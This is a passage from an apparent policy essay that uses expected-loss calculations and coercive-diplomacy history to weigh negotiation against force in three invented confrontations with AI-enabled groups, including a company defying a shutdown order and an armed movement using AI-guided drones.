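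Setting a at 0.5 is also more optimistic than it sounds, because several things have to go right. For example, a is about 0.5 if the government has a 90% chance of reaching someone with authority, an 80% chance of then agreeing terms with them, and a 70% chance that the whole group then complies.

Doubt about who is responsible weakens the case for a strike. If officials are 80% sure of the culprit, and a strike on the right target works 70% of the time, q falls to 0.56. The expected loss from a strike rises from 55 to 76, not counting the harm to an innocent party if officials are wrong.

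Force that does less damage can be as good a choice as force that is more likely to work. Suppose a cyber operation causes a loss of 2 whether or not it works, raises the loss from failure by only 10, and has a 50% chance of success. Its expected loss is 57, almost the same as that of the original strike. But officials may struggle to estimate the chance of success. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that attackers have had trouble predicting the effects of cyber operations with confidence.

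The government can also talk first and strike if the talks fail. Suppose the delay lowers a strike's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.6. The expected loss from a strike would then be 70, but the government would need to strike only half the time, so its overall expected loss would be 5 + 0.5 × 70 = 40, which is lower than for either option alone. Talking first is a mistake if it gives the group too much warning. If an immediate strike has a 0.8 chance of success, its expected loss is 40, and talking first is worse if the delay would cut that chance below 0.6.

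The comparison leaves out concessions and the encouragement they give to imitators, which officials could count as disadvantages of talks. It also leaves out the law, so lawyers should remove unlawful options before anyone makes the comparison.

### A threat with a way out

A threat can make a deal more likely even if the government never carries it out. The political scientist Alexander George studied seven American attempts to use threats this way, and in *Forceful Persuasion* (1992) he presented coercive diplomacy as an alternative to war. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, reserve the term for efforts to make an opponent stop or undo something it has already started. They call using threats to take something new from a victim blackmail. By that standard, Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was a doubtful case of coercive diplomacy, because he wanted the company to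 give up limits that were already in its terms.

Against an AI-enabled group, the strategy would need four parts:

- A clear demand. "Disconnect these two data centres and admit inspectors" is something both sides can check. "Stop endangering the public" isn't.
- A deadline, so that the group can't use talks to stall.
- A credible threat to impose a cost that the group cares about and expects to suffer if it refuses.
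- An assurance that the pressure will end if the group complies, perhaps with something extra to make complying easier.

The size of the demand matters most, because it affects how hard the opponent resists. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but not that Fidel Castro be removed, and he offered concessions. In 1941, by contrast, the United States wanted Japan to leave China and give up its regional ambitions, and it cut off the oil that Japan's military needed. Japan's leaders saw no acceptable way out and attacked Pearl Harbor. Similarly, a company would find it much easier to pause one model than to hand over its whole business.

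George and Simons describe four ways an ultimatum can go wrong. The opponent may think it is a bluff, reject it as humiliating, attack first, or comply just enough to weaken the pressure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American officials feared that Saddam Hussein would withdraw from only part of Kuwait. An AI company could similarly close its public service but keep running the model internally. The government should therefore say in advance what full compliance means.

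Deadlines are risky here because a group given three days to comply could use that time to copy its model. A government could set a deadline of a few hours for cutting network links and allow weeks to settle everything else.

Governments can also apply pressure gradually, or make one small threat and see what happens. This works better against a company with large data centres than against a gang that can move overnight. If governments use force at all, they use just enough to show they are serious. In 1961 Kennedy told American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their military uniforms. Cutting the power to one of a company's sites for an hour might send a similar message.

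### When coercive diplomacy fails

Only two of George's seven cases, Laos and Cuba, were clear successes. In both, the opponent believed that it had to respond quickly, that refusal would lead to something much worse and that the United States cared more about the outcome. The terms of the settlement were also clear. None of the other five cases clearly had more than one of these four features.

Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, found 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005 to use coercive diplomacy to stop aggression, terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Only five had lasting success. He argues that against a determined opponent, a coercer must credibly threaten to defeat it quickly and with few losses, set a deadline, promise not to make further demands, and offer inducements. Western governments met all these conditions seven times, and each time the opponent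 complied at least temporarily.

That record may partly reflect easier cases, since governments are more willing to make serious threats when they expect to win with few losses. Jakobsen also goes too far when he says coercion is bound to fail without all four elements. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 without an explicit threat of force, yet he counts this as one of the five lasting successes.

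Governments find it hard to both frighten and reassure an opponent, because the power that makes a state's threat believable also lets it make new demands later. An armed movement that can't rely on a court to enforce a deal might therefore want another state to hold frozen funds and release them in stages.

Coercion is also likely to fail if the group's leaders expect to lose power or their lives by complying. In 1994 the United States persuaded Haiti's military rulers to leave by combining a credible threat of invasion with an offer of comfortable exile. A government may have good reasons not to offer criminals a similar deal, but it should then expect them to resist harder.

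The strategy works worst against people who are hard to find, want something the government can't grant and are willing to die. It failed against al-Qaeda. Jakobsen thinks governments can use it against such groups only indirectly, by pressuring states and less extreme groups that help them. In 2001, for example, American threats and inducements persuaded Pakistan to support the war against the Taliban, though its cooperation didn't last.

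### Agreement before deployment

States could face a similar choice when dealing with each other, sometimes called the "rival AI deployment problem". Suppose a state has convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It could accept this, negotiate an agreement before deployment, or threaten sanctions, sabotage or military strikes.

The argument for seeking agreement first is that the alternatives look worse. If the state does nothing, its rival alone decides how safe the AI has to be and what to use it for. Threats might delay the rival, but they could also start a war neither side wanted. An agreement would bar deployment until developers could show the AI was safe, and would limit its use. Most governments could probably accept using it for medical or clean energy research, but fundamental physics would be harder to agree on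 because it could lead to new weapons.

This ranking is persuasive only if the agreement has a reasonable chance of holding, and nobody knows whether states could check one another's compliance well enough. They could give notice of large training runs, or use a lock that two governments have to open together before a run begins. The argument also depends on a state knowing how much progress its rival has made.

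The ranking separates threats from agreements too sharply. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to limit its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States later left the deal and reimposed sanctions, which gives other governments and groups a reason to doubt similar assurances.

Parts of this idea could work with a company. The government could hold one of the two keys to the company's largest data centre and let the company continue with medical research. Holding a key would be much less useful with a gang, which could run its model somewhere else.

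### More than two options

Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, offer a RAND framework for decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks. It gives officials guiding questions about seven kinds of action: working with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. A cabinet that worked through all seven would have to consider arrests, frozen accounts and help from cloud companies as well as a strike. The framework is about attacks by malicious actors, so it fits a gang better than a company that refuses an order.

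Hodgson and colleagues also recommend more wargames, more AI expertise in government, stronger critical infrastructure and the careful use of AI in cyber defence. Some of these measures would change the comparison of losses. Suppose the government spends 15 on protecting hospitals and power stations, which halves D to 50. Including that cost, talks now come to 45. A strike still comes to 55 if a failed strike would provoke as much retaliation as before. In this example, the two options were tied before the spending, and talks are now better.

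### Three invented cases

Here is how the method might work in three imaginary confrontations:

| Confrontation | Talks | Force | First choice | New fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company defies a shutdown order | 25 | 35 | Talks, backed by legal pressure | Executives have begun copying the weights abroad |
| An anonymous criminal network attacks from abroad | 41 | 64 | Defence, at a cost of 28 | Police learn who the operators are and can arrest them |
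| An armed movement has known leaders and a host state | 50 | 95 | Talks, with pressure on the host state | The host state agrees to help with a strike |

#### The company

In a hypothetical case, a company refuses a court order to switch off a model that has been breaking into other firms' systems. Its executives still answer calls, and it has three known data centres. With D at 100, w at 5 and a at 0.8, the expected harm from talks is 25. An armed police raid has a 0.9 chance of success, but k is 20 because hospitals and banks use the company's other models. With e at 50, the expected harm from the raid is 35.

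The government should talk to the company while asking suppliers and network operators to prepare to cut it off. It could give the company until the evening to disconnect the model, and promise that the company can appeal and keep the rest of its business running. But officials may have no tested way to shut the model down if the company refuses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that governments should build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI before they need them, and lists how to design an emergency plan as an open research question.

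Suppose an employee reports that executives have begun sending the model weights abroad. If *a* falls to 0.3, talks have an expected loss of 75, so the police should raid at once. But if a complete copy has already left the country, the raid's chance of success might be only 0.4. Its expected loss would then be 110, and talks would again be the better choice. Officials would need to find out quickly whether the transfer had finished.

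#### The criminal network

A criminal network is locking hospitals' files and demanding money through an anonymous chat page. The damage is smaller, with D at 40, but a is only 0.1 because each member could keep a copy of the tools. With w at 5, the total for talks is 41. The total for attacking a rented server abroad would be 64, with k at 10, q at 0.1 and e at 20. Spending 8 on emergency defences and account closures would halve the damage, for a total of 28. Officials could keep the chat open to look for clues.

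Repairing hospitals' systems may also do more good than destroying one gang's server if novices can now replace a defeated gang. RAND's earlier study found no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance, but *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available in April 2026 made offensive hacking much more accessible, even to people without special expertise.

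Learning who the operators are would change the decision. If local police can arrest them, with k at 2, q at 0.8 and e at 5, the expected loss falls to 11. If the host state refuses to help, a strike with a 0.7 chance of success has an expected loss of 28, no better than defence. The case for a strike becomes stronger if the network is also about to do something far worse. With D at 200, the expected loss is 76 for the strike and 108 for defences that still halve the damage.

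#### The armed movement

An armed movement is using a downloaded AI model to guide cheap drones into airports. Its leaders live openly in a neighbouring country, and another state has offered to mediate. With D at 100, w at 10 and a at 0.6, talks have an expected loss of 50. A strike without the host state's consent has only a 0.5 chance of success, and e is 60 because the host might fight back. With k at 15, the strike has an expected loss of 95.

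The government should accept the mediation and pressure the host. It could demand that the host close the movement's drone workshops within two weeks, threaten sanctions if the host refuses, and promise to drop the threat if it complies. Evidence that the movement's leaders were negotiating in bad faith wouldn't justify a strike without the host's consent. Even if that evidence lowered a to 0.3, the loss from talks would be 80, still less than the 95 from such a strike.

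The host's help could make a strike the better choice. If the host shared intelligence and consented to a strike, q might rise to 0.8 and e fall to 20, which would lower the strike's cost to 39. But officials should first ask whether the host would arrest the leaders or press them to settle. If the host's pressure raised the chance of a lasting deal above 0.71, talks would again cost less than the strike.

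### How much weight the numbers can bear

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares a government making threats to a poker player who can see only his own cards. If the government knew how determined its opponent was, it could easily choose what to demand. Officials who don't know often assume that the opponent thinks as they do. In 1965 President Johnson privately insisted that North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, couldn't resist an American offer of aid, but Ho cared far more about winning in South Vietnam than Johnson realised.

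Ranges can show this uncertainty. If a could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected loss from talks in the original example is between 35 and 75. If q could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss from a strike is between 40 and 85. These ranges overlap too much for the calculation to show which option is better, so officials would do better to look for information that narrows them.

A cautious government might allow an irreversible strike only if it would do better than talks even with the lowest plausible q and the highest plausible a. Here, those values give a loss of 85 for the strike and 35 for talks, so the strike would clearly fail the test. This rule deliberately favours talks, which makes sense if the government can still strike later but could be disastrous if the group will soon be out of reach.

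Very large losses can also outweigh everything else in the sum, even when their probabilities are guesses that nobody can check. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 1% chance that the group's AI would cause a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000 if the group kept it. That adds 1,000 to D and breaks the tie in favour of a strike, with an expected loss of 355 against 555 for talks. Another adviser then suggests a 1% chance that a failed strike would start a nuclear war that is just as bad. That adds 1,000 to e and raises the expected loss from a strike to 655, so talks become the better option.

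Officials shouldn't ignore unlikely catastrophes, but they should first compare talks and force without counting them, then examine the evidence for each catastrophe separately. They should look for catastrophes that could follow from either option, since an adviser who wants a strike will tend to think of disasters that follow from waiting. A small chance of catastrophe is usually a better argument for quick, reversible precautions than for a strike that could cause a different catastrophe.

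Leaders may also choose numbers that support a decision they have already made. In the original example, a minister who wants a strike could justify it by raising q from 0.7 to 0.8, and nobody could prove him wrong. As a safeguard, separate teams could estimate a and q before ministers discuss the options, and record their reasons and what evidence would change their estimates.

Thresholds set before a crisis are harder to manipulate than those set during one. Smith and colleagues report that the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan in advance. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations moved too slowly once the crisis had begun. A government could decide beforehand that it won't bomb a group unless two agencies have independently identified it and gentler measures have failed or would take too long. A determined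 leader could still break that rule but would have to explain why.

Trying reversible steps first limits the damage from a bad estimate. If a government freezes the wrong company's accounts, it can release them and pay compensation, while bombing the wrong data centre may kill people. The main risk is that a mild first step warns the group. If the group could copy its model within hours, the government may need to cut the network links, freeze the accounts and arrest the leaders all at once.
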